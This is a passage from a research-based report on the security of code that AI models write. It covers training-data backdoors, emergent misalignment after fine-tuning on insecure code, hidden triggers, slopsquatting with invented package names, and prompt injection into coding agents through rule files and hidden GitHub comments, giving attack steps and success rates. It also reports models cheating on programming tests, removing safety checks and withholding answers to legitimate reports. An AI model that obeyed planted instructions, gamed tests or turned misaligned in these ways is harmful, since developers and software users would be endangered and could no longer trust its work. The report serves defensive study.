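600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion tokens  = 0.0035%
13 billion parameters:  420,000 / 260 billion tokens = 0.00016%
```

If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

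None of these experiments involved insecure code, and their results may not apply to it. A trigger phrase presumably appears nowhere in the clean data, so training on that data doesn't counteract the poisoned documents. But if an attack promotes ECB, an insecure encryption mode, every clean file that chooses a safe mode counteracts it. The number of poisoned examples such an attack needs might therefore grow with the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

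They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which was small even by the standards of 2025.

Still, the result suggests that a developer should judge a data filter by how many poisoned documents it leaves behind rather than by the share it removes. If an attacker plants 5,000 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 500 remain, twice as many as these backdoors required. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has one advantage because the attacker has to act first. The developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model, provided somebody kept a record of what went into the training set and where it came from.

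### Irrelevant words that change the code

Words in a request can also affect the security of a model's code, even when there is no evidence of an attack. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied a phrase in its general instructions that said who the code was for.

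CrowdStrike reports that the model wrote significantly less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Without such a mention, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

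CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each wording, so the 27.2% figure for Tibet represents 68 programs, compared with about 48 expected at the normal rate. Among 121 wordings, a few differences of that size could arise by chance. The repeated effect of politically sensitive subjects is therefore more convincing evidence than the Tibet figure or any other single percentage.

An AI judge rated the code, and it was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also rated. If its mistakes were equally common with and without the political phrases, they would tend to make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

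CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups. Those associations might then affect its code.

Another, less political explanation is that code models can be sensitive to irrelevant details. In the Copilot tests by Pearce and colleagues, the number of vulnerable programs varied even with the name of the file's author. A phrase about Tibet might interfere with the coding task, or lead the model to imitate a different kind of training text. This doesn't readily explain why politically sensitive phrases stood out, but CrowdStrike gives few figures for the other phrases. Whatever the cause, companies should test a coding assistant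 in the environment where they will use it, as CrowdStrike advises, because a general benchmark may never include the words that affect the assistant's code.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers gave no warning. Afterwards, GPT-4o sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or argued that AI should enslave humans, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind.

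The best-known figure, that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose because they produced interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. On the eight questions, the rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled a coding task.

Two control experiments helped narrow the cause. In one, the requests were the same but the answers contained secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

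The second control shows that the code alone can't explain the effect. If a user asks for a login page and gets `login_joined` without warning, the assistant has put that user in danger. If a teacher asks for an example of SQL injection and gets the same function, the assistant has been helpful. Betley's team suggested that the model learns something from the apparent intent behind the answer.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it less consistent in open models. They fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and compared the two versions. Only the two largest instruction-trained models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs, while three others were significantly more misaligned in one run. The results also depend on the questions asked. Another team found misaligned answers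 in several models with about 30 billion parameters after selecting prompts that left room for a harmful reply.

### Competing explanations

One explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model imitates. During its initial training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. A malicious person would plausibly write insecure answers, so fine-tuning on those answers makes the model more likely to imitate malicious people in other ways too.

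In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into about two million patterns, called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. Strengthening this feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less frequent.

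Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. These experiments show that the features can cause misaligned answers, but are less conclusive about whether fine-tuning works mainly through these features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strengthens the case by identifying the relevant part of a model before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing it with randomly chosen parts.

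Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona explains little. They used the original model's internal activity to measure each test prompt's distance from the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. They found no consistent relationship between the two when they simply told a model to be evil.

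They also dispute the idea that all misaligned models share one internal "direction" of misalignment. They took a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it to 1.3%.

The correlation is probably higher than it would be for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported each model's best-performing layer. Distance also can't explain why only the insecure dataset caused misalignment in Betley's experiment, because the secure dataset used the same requests and any test question is therefore equally close to both. Distance may predict where misalignment appears, but something about the answers must determine whether it appears at all. Both explanations could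 therefore be partly right.

Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise overtraining. In their experiments, models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, and models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. This account describes when misalignment occurs better than it explains why it takes the form it does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested. It adds that measured rates of misalignment can change substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

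### Remedies and hidden triggers

The effect seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers almost disappeared. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training earlier instead. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, they found a point where the model had learned at least 90% of the task but was not yet significantly misaligned. Early stopping may keep such a model from giving murderous advice, but the model still writes insecure code because that was the task it learned.

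Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it when they tested the model. This almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by training on three datasets, including one of insecure code.

Tan and colleagues showed how this works in a simpler experiment, training a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so the model's general behaviour had to change less to fit the examples. An instruction about coding that didn't mention the flaws didn't have this benefit. The same reasoning would explain why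 training on insecure code requested for a security class had seemed harmless.

Inoculation can also protect against some backdoors. Tan and colleagues trained a model on examples in which a trigger always preceded insecure code, and its answers became misaligned whenever the trigger appeared. Instructing the model that it was evil only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" greatly reduced this misalignment, even though the instruction didn't identify the trigger. A developer would still have to suspect a backdoor in the data. Inoculation also didn't stop the models from writing insecure code.

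In April 2026, some of the researchers behind the original discovery reported a more serious problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested models after common remedies, first with the usual questions and then with cues that resembled the training data:

| Training | Model | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with harmless conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
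| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for education | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue in the first two rows was an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string. In the third row, the cue was the user's mention of preparing materials for a class. The well-known control therefore did not completely remove the effect, at least in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o showed almost none of it under the same conditions.

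Later training on harmless conversations worked better than mixing in harmless data. It reduced the rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the cue to less than one in 200. When harmless data was mixed in, the model looked safe on the usual questions but still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time when the cue was present. A request to fill in a template, which can act as the cue, is a normal part of a coding assistant's job.

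Inoculated models also had hidden triggers. After training with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when Dubiński and colleagues told it, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code did.

Inoculation can still be useful. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which it reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% during reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. In that setting, a model learns from its own attempts and writes out its reasoning, and both seem to help. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, its triggered misalignment was 11.6% if it learned from its own answers and 21.6% if it learned from another model's. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on reasoning as well as answers also reduced the effect.

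A developer checking for hidden misalignment needs to know what was in the training data so that the tests can include similar prompts. Otherwise, the cue that triggers the misalignment may be almost impossible to guess.

### Ordinary public code

Researchers have not shown that ordinary training on imperfect public code causes emergent misalignment. In the closest test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects. After they excluded models that became incoherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The feature associated with malicious characters was not very active either.

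This is reassuring, but models trained on human-written data became incoherent after only five to ten training steps, so the ones that passed the coherence check may have had little time to become misaligned. Wang and colleagues say their results do not rule out the effect.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues say that every dataset known to cause the effect came from a language model.

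One possible reason is that an honest mistake looks different from sabotage. In Betley's dataset, an assistant answered every request with insecure code and never mentioned it. Public code comes from many people, most of whom are trying to write something that works, and a flaw may be hard to see without the rest of the project. But the form of the answers could matter as much as their apparent intent, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

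Training data can also do harm when nobody intended it to. For example, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) identifies examples in Tulu, a public collection of fine-tuning data, that weaken a model's safety. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks may also cause unintended harm. Wang and colleagues tested models that had learned to cheat on programming tests. These models gave no misaligned answers in the main evaluation, but they were more likely to claim results from tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks.

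The experiment with human-written vulnerable code used general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. A model that is misaligned only in coding contexts could pass them, as the mixed-data models did. Repeating the experiment with the Python template would be a much better test of whether flawed public code has a similar hidden effect.

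## Attacks through the packages and files a coding agent uses

An attacker who can't get anything into a model's training data can still compromise the code it writes. One way is through packages, ready-made software that programs download by name. Another is through text that a coding agent reads while it works, such as a settings file or a bug report.

### Packages that do not exist

Python programmers get most of their packages from PyPI, and JavaScript programmers get theirs from npm. Both are registries, public collections from which a command such as `pip install` fetches a package by name. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Installing a package can immediately run code on the user's computer.

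A model writes package names one token at a time, so it sometimes produces a plausible name that no package has. This is called a package hallucination. Trying to install the package normally fails with an error. But an attacker can ask the same model programming questions, collect the made-up names in its answers, and register malicious packages under them. The next user who is given one of these names and installs the package gets the attacker's code and sees no error. Security specialists call this attack slopsquatting, after "slop" (low-quality AI output) and typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspelled names of popular packages.

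Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models from 2023 and early 2024 programming requests, some taken from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and others written by a language model from descriptions of popular packages. They collected 576,000 pieces of code and also asked the models which packages were needed. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% were invented. On average, the commercial models, all of them GPT models, invented 5.2% of the names they gave, and the open models invented 21.7%.

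The attack works only if a model invents the same package name again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by repeating requests.

However, this test repeated the exact wording of each request, and real users word their requests differently. The whole study produced 440,445 mentions of 205,474 different invented names, so the average name appeared only about twice. A single model produced 81% of the names. Most invented names are probably useless to an attacker, who needs names that models will give to many users.

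Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes the best-known test of such a name. The researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models repeatedly recommended `pip install huggingface-cli`, although no such package existed. Lanyado registered a harmless, empty package under that name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. It is unclear how many of these downloads were due to AI, because automated systems that copy or scan a registry also download packages, and people could have guessed the package name from the real command `huggingface-cli`.

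### Invented names in 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same requests to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, they invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek, the only model with open weights, was no longer an outlier. Some articles still quote rates of 4.62% to 6.10% from an earlier version of the paper. Churilov has replaced those rates, mainly because they included some correct import statements counted as errors.

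These rates are close to those of the best commercial models in 2024, but the comparison is rough because Churilov took names from the code's install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly got them by asking the models. The five models also could not look anything up, which an agent can do, and stronger models have since appeared.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they accounted for 42% of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of models from four companies. The concentration also helps defenders, because a registry can block a short list of names. PyPI's rules already prevented anyone from registering most of the PyPI names on an earlier version of the list.

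Churilov then found that within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed. The list of shared names had accidentally been public during this time, but those names were not registered noticeably more often than the others, though the study could have detected only a large difference. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which malware had previously been available.

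This is evidence that malware has appeared under names that models invent, but not that anyone installed it on a model's advice. Other reports also fall short of a confirmed slopsquatting attack:

- **A demonstration:** Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, describes researchers who used invented names to run code through popular AI assistants. According to *HalluSquatting*, an article on Developpez.com, these were names of code repositories.
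- **Real malware with an uncertain link to AI:** Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports that attackers uploaded nearly 800 malicious packages to npm in 48 hours. The names resembled those that models invent, but a plausible name is not proof that a model suggested it.
- **A related attack:** 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴*, a Taiwanese news article, describes a campaign linked to North Korea. The attackers published working packages with documentation designed to make language models recommend them, and hid the malware in further packages that these depended on. Here the attackers chose the names themselves and did not rely on a model's mistake.

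### Checking names before installation

Checking that a package exists before installing it does not protect against an attacker who has registered an invented name, because the name then passes the check. The check catches only invented names that nobody has registered, and trying to install those would just cause an error.

A suggested package can also exist but be the wrong one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes a user who wants to extract tables from PDF files and is told to install `tabula`, which formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The correct package is `tabula-py`.

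A stricter approach lets agents install only packages from an approved list. This would stop most slopsquatting, but someone has to maintain the list, and developers have to wait for approval when they need a new package. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) proposes a compromise that combines an existence check with a classifier that looks for suspicious features in a package's name and registry entry. With this system, 76% of runs on 300 requests produced code without invented packages. The models tested invented names in 0 to 10% of cases on routine requests but in 40% to 73% on requests designed to elicit them, so any single rate depends heavily on the requests used.

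Developers can also try to make models invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues tested three methods on two small open models:

| Method | Invented names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | Invented names, CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Adding suitable real packages to the request | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Asking the model to check its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with only real packages | 2.7% | 10.3% |

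Fine-tuning worked best, but it roughly halved the share of programming problems that DeepSeek Coder solved at the first attempt, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a later comparison of eight models, also found that adding real packages to the request reduced the share of invented Python package names, from 24.7% to 11.5%. But one method that changes how the model picks its tokens raised the share to 32.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring the model as it writes. Any such method needs a list of valid names, and if the list is a current copy of the registry, it includes any names attackers have registered.

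### From reading a file to running a command

Attackers can try to influence which package a coding agent chooses, rather than wait for a model to invent a package name they can exploit. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) studies attacks that do this by planting text in the agent's rule files. These files contain standing instructions, such as how to format code, and developers often download files written by others.

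This is a form of prompt injection, and it can do much more than change a package name. A typical attack works like this:

1. An attacker adds a line to a public rule file, telling AI tools to run a certain command before they start work.
2. A developer downloads the file and asks an agent to tidy up a project. The agent's software puts the request, the rule file and some of the project's code into one long text.
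3. The model works out what to write next from all of this text. Labels can mark where each part came from, but the labels are also just text, and nothing guarantees that the model will give the developer's words priority.
4. The model writes a request to run the attacker's command.
5. Ordinary software runs the command with the developer's permissions and adds the result to the text. If the command failed, the model can try another.

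The original Copilot had no equivalent of the last step, so the same line could at worst have made it suggest bad code.

An agent's skill also saves the attacker work. In one experiment, the planted text only described, in ordinary English, a search for cloud passwords. The agent wrote the commands itself. It first searched the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the users' own folders.

### Measured success rates

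That example comes from *Your AI, My Shell*, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They wrote 314 malicious instructions based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods attackers use, and planted them in rule files for five projects. They set two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, to run commands without asking. They then asked the editors to revise each project according to its rules, and recorded the commands the agents ran.

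When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. The researchers compared editors and models on one of the projects:

| Editor | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
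| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that even partly matched the malicious instruction, and many of the instructions were only to collect information about the computer. In a manual check, the agent had carried out the whole action in about 90% of the successful attacks. Attacks meant to send data out of the computer succeeded less often, 55.6% of the time on average.

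The wording of the planted text mattered far more than the developer's request. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded for each of five developer requests. When the researchers removed the wording that presented the command as a compulsory first step, at most one succeeded.

Newer agents still follow planted instructions, though the rates vary widely. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested agents on projects with malicious instructions in a configuration file or a test file. With a plainly worded request, the results from roughly 40 runs each were:

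| Agent and model | Success, configuration file | Success, test file |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 51.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% | 12.5% |

GPT-5.4 followed the instructions in the test file about four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, another agent program. As with Cursor and Copilot, knowing which model an agent uses reveals little about how safe the agent is. These rates can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the attacks and tasks were different.

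### Attacks on real projects

To find out how often people try this outside experiments, Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub for text in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display to people but agents usually receive. They found 2,281 hidden messages to AI agents. Only 43 were attacks, or one attack for every 3.3 million items searched. This is a minimum, because the search left out visible instructions.

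The attacks were rare, but 19 of them targeted projects belonging to six major technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The most common aim, also in 19 cases, was to steal secrets such as access keys. In July 2026, for example, an attacker filed an ordinary-looking bug report with the project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. In a hidden comment, the attacker instructed the project's own AI agent, which looks for duplicate reports, to copy an access key to a place where it could leak.

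Nakibly and Babo counted attempts and did not establish whether any of them worked. Instead, they replayed all 43 attacks against five current models, with simulated tools that couldn't do any damage:

| Model | Followed the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
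| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

This is much better than the results from 2025, but with no successes in 43 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. The researchers recorded only each model's first response, and an attacker who can test attacks in advance may find one that works. Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, is also the kind a project might choose to sort every incoming bug report.

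Resisting an attack can also keep an agent from doing its legitimate work. Opus 5.5 gave no answer in about half of the runs with the hidden text, and in 6 of 43 runs without it. Someone who only wanted to stop an agent from processing a report might therefore succeed by including an obvious attack.

Removing HTML comments before the text reached the model stopped all eight attacks that had previously succeeded. But two thirds of the hidden messages on GitHub came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance to prevent two agents from taking the same task, and this filter would remove those too. Nakibly and Babo recommend removing hidden text only if an outsider wrote it. That would preserve the projects' own messages, but an attacker could still write instructions in the visible text.

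### Limiting what an agent can do

Since no model resists every attack, developers also need to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Many tools can ask for the user's approval before running a command, but this slows the work down, and developers often turn it off.

Asking for approval before running commands also gives limited protection. Liu and colleagues tested an attack that told the agent to put the malicious command into the project's code rather than rely on running it in the terminal. The agent wrote the malicious code in 277 of 314 cases (88%). When a developer later runs the program, the attacker's command runs too, and nothing prompts the editor to ask for approval. Reviewing the changes before running the program could prevent this if the reviewer notices the extra line.

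Sometimes the fault is in the tool itself. Liu and colleagues cite CVE-2025-65099 in Claude Code and CVE-2025-62222 in Copilot as examples of vulnerabilities that can let commands run before the tool asks whether the user trusts the project. Developers can fix such a flaw with an update, but not a model's tendency to confuse instructions with other text.

Isolation works even when the model has been fooled. If an agent runs on a separate machine with no passwords or access keys, it can't leak them. Nakibly and Babo recommend giving agents that read public bug reports no secrets and only the permissions they need. They didn't test this, but judging by their list of attacks, it should defeat the 19 attempts to steal secrets. It might not stop the eight that tried to make an agent give a false verdict, such as marking a report as already checked, because giving verdicts is the agent's job. Isolation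 also makes an agent less useful, since the agent may need internet access to install packages or a key to test an online service.

Isolating the agent doesn't protect the people who use the finished software, either. One of the 43 attacks targeted a small game on Discord whose owner had a coding agent implement players' suggestions. A player asked for a new command that would also secretly give them a million points, and suggested disguising that part of the code. An agent on a perfectly isolated machine could still have written that code, and the owner would have had to find it in review.

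## Methods for making generated code safer

As `login_never` showed, secure code can be useless, so developers need to know how each method changes both the share of programs that work and the share that work and resist attack. A method that only stopped insecure programs from working would raise the secure share of working code without adding any secure programs.

### Asking for secure code

The cheapest method is a sentence in the prompt. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks, in which agents write a function, a whole file or a large part of a project. They ran four agents on every task, then ran them again with one added sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities":

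| Model | Working, without and with the reminder | Working and secure, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1%, 87.6% | 24.7%, 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3%, 91.8% | 22.0%, 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1%, 87.6% | 21.3%, 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6%, 70.4% | 18.0%, 19.1% |

With the reminder, three of the four models wrote much more secure code with almost no loss of function. Still, 47% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working code was insecure, down from 72%. The reminder did little to reduce flaws that depend on an unstated rule, such as which data a reply may contain or which addresses a server may contact, because a reminder to be careful doesn't specify the rule.

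*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a worse trade-off for Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks. Asking the agent for secure code raised the share of code that was both working and secure only from 86.7% to 87.9%, while the share of working code fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The security gain was small because only about 8% of the agent's working code was insecure without the request.

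*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that a general security reminder reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code but did not remove it.

Longer instructions are not necessarily better. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that a fixed paragraph of security requirements cut scanner findings by about a third in an experiment with 400 generated web applications. The experiment could not separate the effect of the requirements from the effects of a longer prompt or extra libraries. Flood (2026), in *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code*, compared six levels of guidance for the security company IOActive. Examples of secure and insecure code raised the average security score by 1.5 percentage points. At the highest level, which asked models to review and fix their own output, the average gain was zero, and some open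 models did worse than with no guidance. Flood used automated detectors and did not test whether the code worked.

### Naming the likely flaw

Zhao and colleagues tried more specific instructions on SusVibes, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet. In one version, they named the type of flaw the task tests for. In another, the agent first picked the likely types of flaw from a list and then wrote the code with those risks in mind.

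| Instruction | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Flaw named | 55.4% | 15.1% |
| Agent picks the risks | 50.0% | 14.5% |

Letting the agent pick the risks lowered functional correctness by 7 points, while naming the flaw lowered it by 1.6 points, or three tasks out of 186. Zhao and colleagues' summary of these trials applies the 7-point figure to such strategies in general. Neither version improved results much, since the number of working and secure solutions rose from 22 to 28 at best.

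These gains are much smaller than those from the one-sentence reminder, but they are measured from a different starting point. The SusVibes agents already had a general reminder, so the table shows only what a more specific instruction adds.

When the agent picked the risks itself, it chose 7.2 types of flaw per task on average, although a typical task tests for only one. It still often missed the relevant type, including it in about 67% of cases where its code was secure and 56% of cases where the code worked but was insecure. The irrelevant choices may have done harm, because *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that warnings about the wrong risks can make guidance less effective. That paper proposes using a separate model to choose the risks.

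Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested another way to choose them. Software selected requirements from a security manual based on the text of the task, without access to the benchmark's attacks. Farinha compared this with the plain task and with a prompt that named the flaws under test. There were three runs on the same 28 BaxBench applications, one with Claude Opus 4.5 and two with Claude Code and Opus 4.7. Added together, they give:

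| Prompt | Working, of 84 | Working and secure, of 84 | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 73 | 51 | 70% |
| Requirements from the manual | 58 | 49 | 84% |
| Tested flaws named | 67 | 58 | 87% |

The manual raised the share of working code that was secure by 14 points, but the developer would have ended up with two fewer programs that both worked and were secure. Farinha, who wrote the manual, emphasises the secure share.

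However, some of the lost function is due to the tests. One application failed because it required passwords of at least eight characters and the functional test used `pass1`. Another would not start because the secret key supplied by the benchmark was too short. A real user might want both checks, or might have thousands of existing customers with short passwords. Whether the checks count as failures depends on requirements that the task did not state.

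Security guidance can also introduce vulnerabilities. Ma and colleagues compared pairs of programs, one written with specific guidance and one without. For requests that conflict with good security practice, in up to 19% of pairs the program written without guidance was secure and the one written with it was vulnerable, and the net gain from guidance fell to 12 percentage points. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the researchers generated each program afresh and a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

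### Feeding warnings back to the model

Instead of predicting the flaw, a developer can let a scanner look for it and pass the warnings to the model. Lunghi and colleagues designed a method called Steering that does this while the model is still writing:

1. The scanner Semgrep checks the unfinished program after each line, provided that the code so far is valid.
2. If Semgrep raises a warning, ordinary software deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
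3. The software adds the warning and a suggested remedy to the prompt.
4. The model continues from the remaining code. This can happen up to five times.

They compared Steering with FDSP, which sends the model a scanner's report on the finished program and tries several repairs, and with Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without a scanner. The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of their three models, were:

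| Method | RiskyPy: working | RiskyPy: working and secure | BaxBench: working | BaxBench: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 52.5% | 65.9% | 38.9% |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 65.1% | 37.7% |

Steering, FDSP and Self-Refine all made generated code safer on RiskyPy, whose tasks favour scanners, but the code lost some functionality. Steering used by far the fewest tokens, 1.7 times as many as ordinary generation, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine.

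On BaxBench, following the scanner's advice was often a mistake. The benchmark runs each server in an isolated container and tests it from outside, so the task requires the server to accept outside connections. Semgrep warns about exactly that setting:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")     # required by the task, but Semgrep warns
app.run(host="127.0.0.1")   # no warning, but outsiders can't connect
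```

The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. Both the functional tests and the attacks then failed because they could not reach the server. Steering would look like progress to someone who measured only security, because it reduced the share of applications that the attacks broke into from 32.1% to 22.2%.

The other two models, both from the older Qwen2.5 family, did not improve significantly with any of the methods. They often broke the program when a repair required restructuring it. Scanner feedback may therefore work better with current models, but those models will still need protection from bad advice.

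A static analyzer can estimate the overall share of secure programs quite well and still give a model poor guidance about the program it is working on. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 generated programs and judged 61% of them secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure, but only 65% of its results matched the human judgement. For CodeQL, the match was 61%, no better than calling every program secure.

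Repairs can introduce flaws too. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), feedback reduced scanner findings by 42% to 57%, depending on how much information the model received, but 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced new vulnerabilities. Developers should rerun both the functional and the security tests after each repair.

Fixing a flaw also seems to do little to make the agent's next program safer. *PRECEPT* (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks that tested for the same type of flaw. Claude Code fixed most of the flaws it was asked to fix, but it was almost as likely to write an insecure solution to a later task as without the earlier fix.

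### Review by a model

A model can review code for flaws that no scanner rule describes. The Self-Refine results suggest that a capable model can improve its own code this way, since DeepSeek gained 11 points on RiskyPy without a scanner. But for Qwen2.5 72B, the same method lowered the share of working and secure programs from 34.7% to 25.6%, mainly because it broke so many programs.

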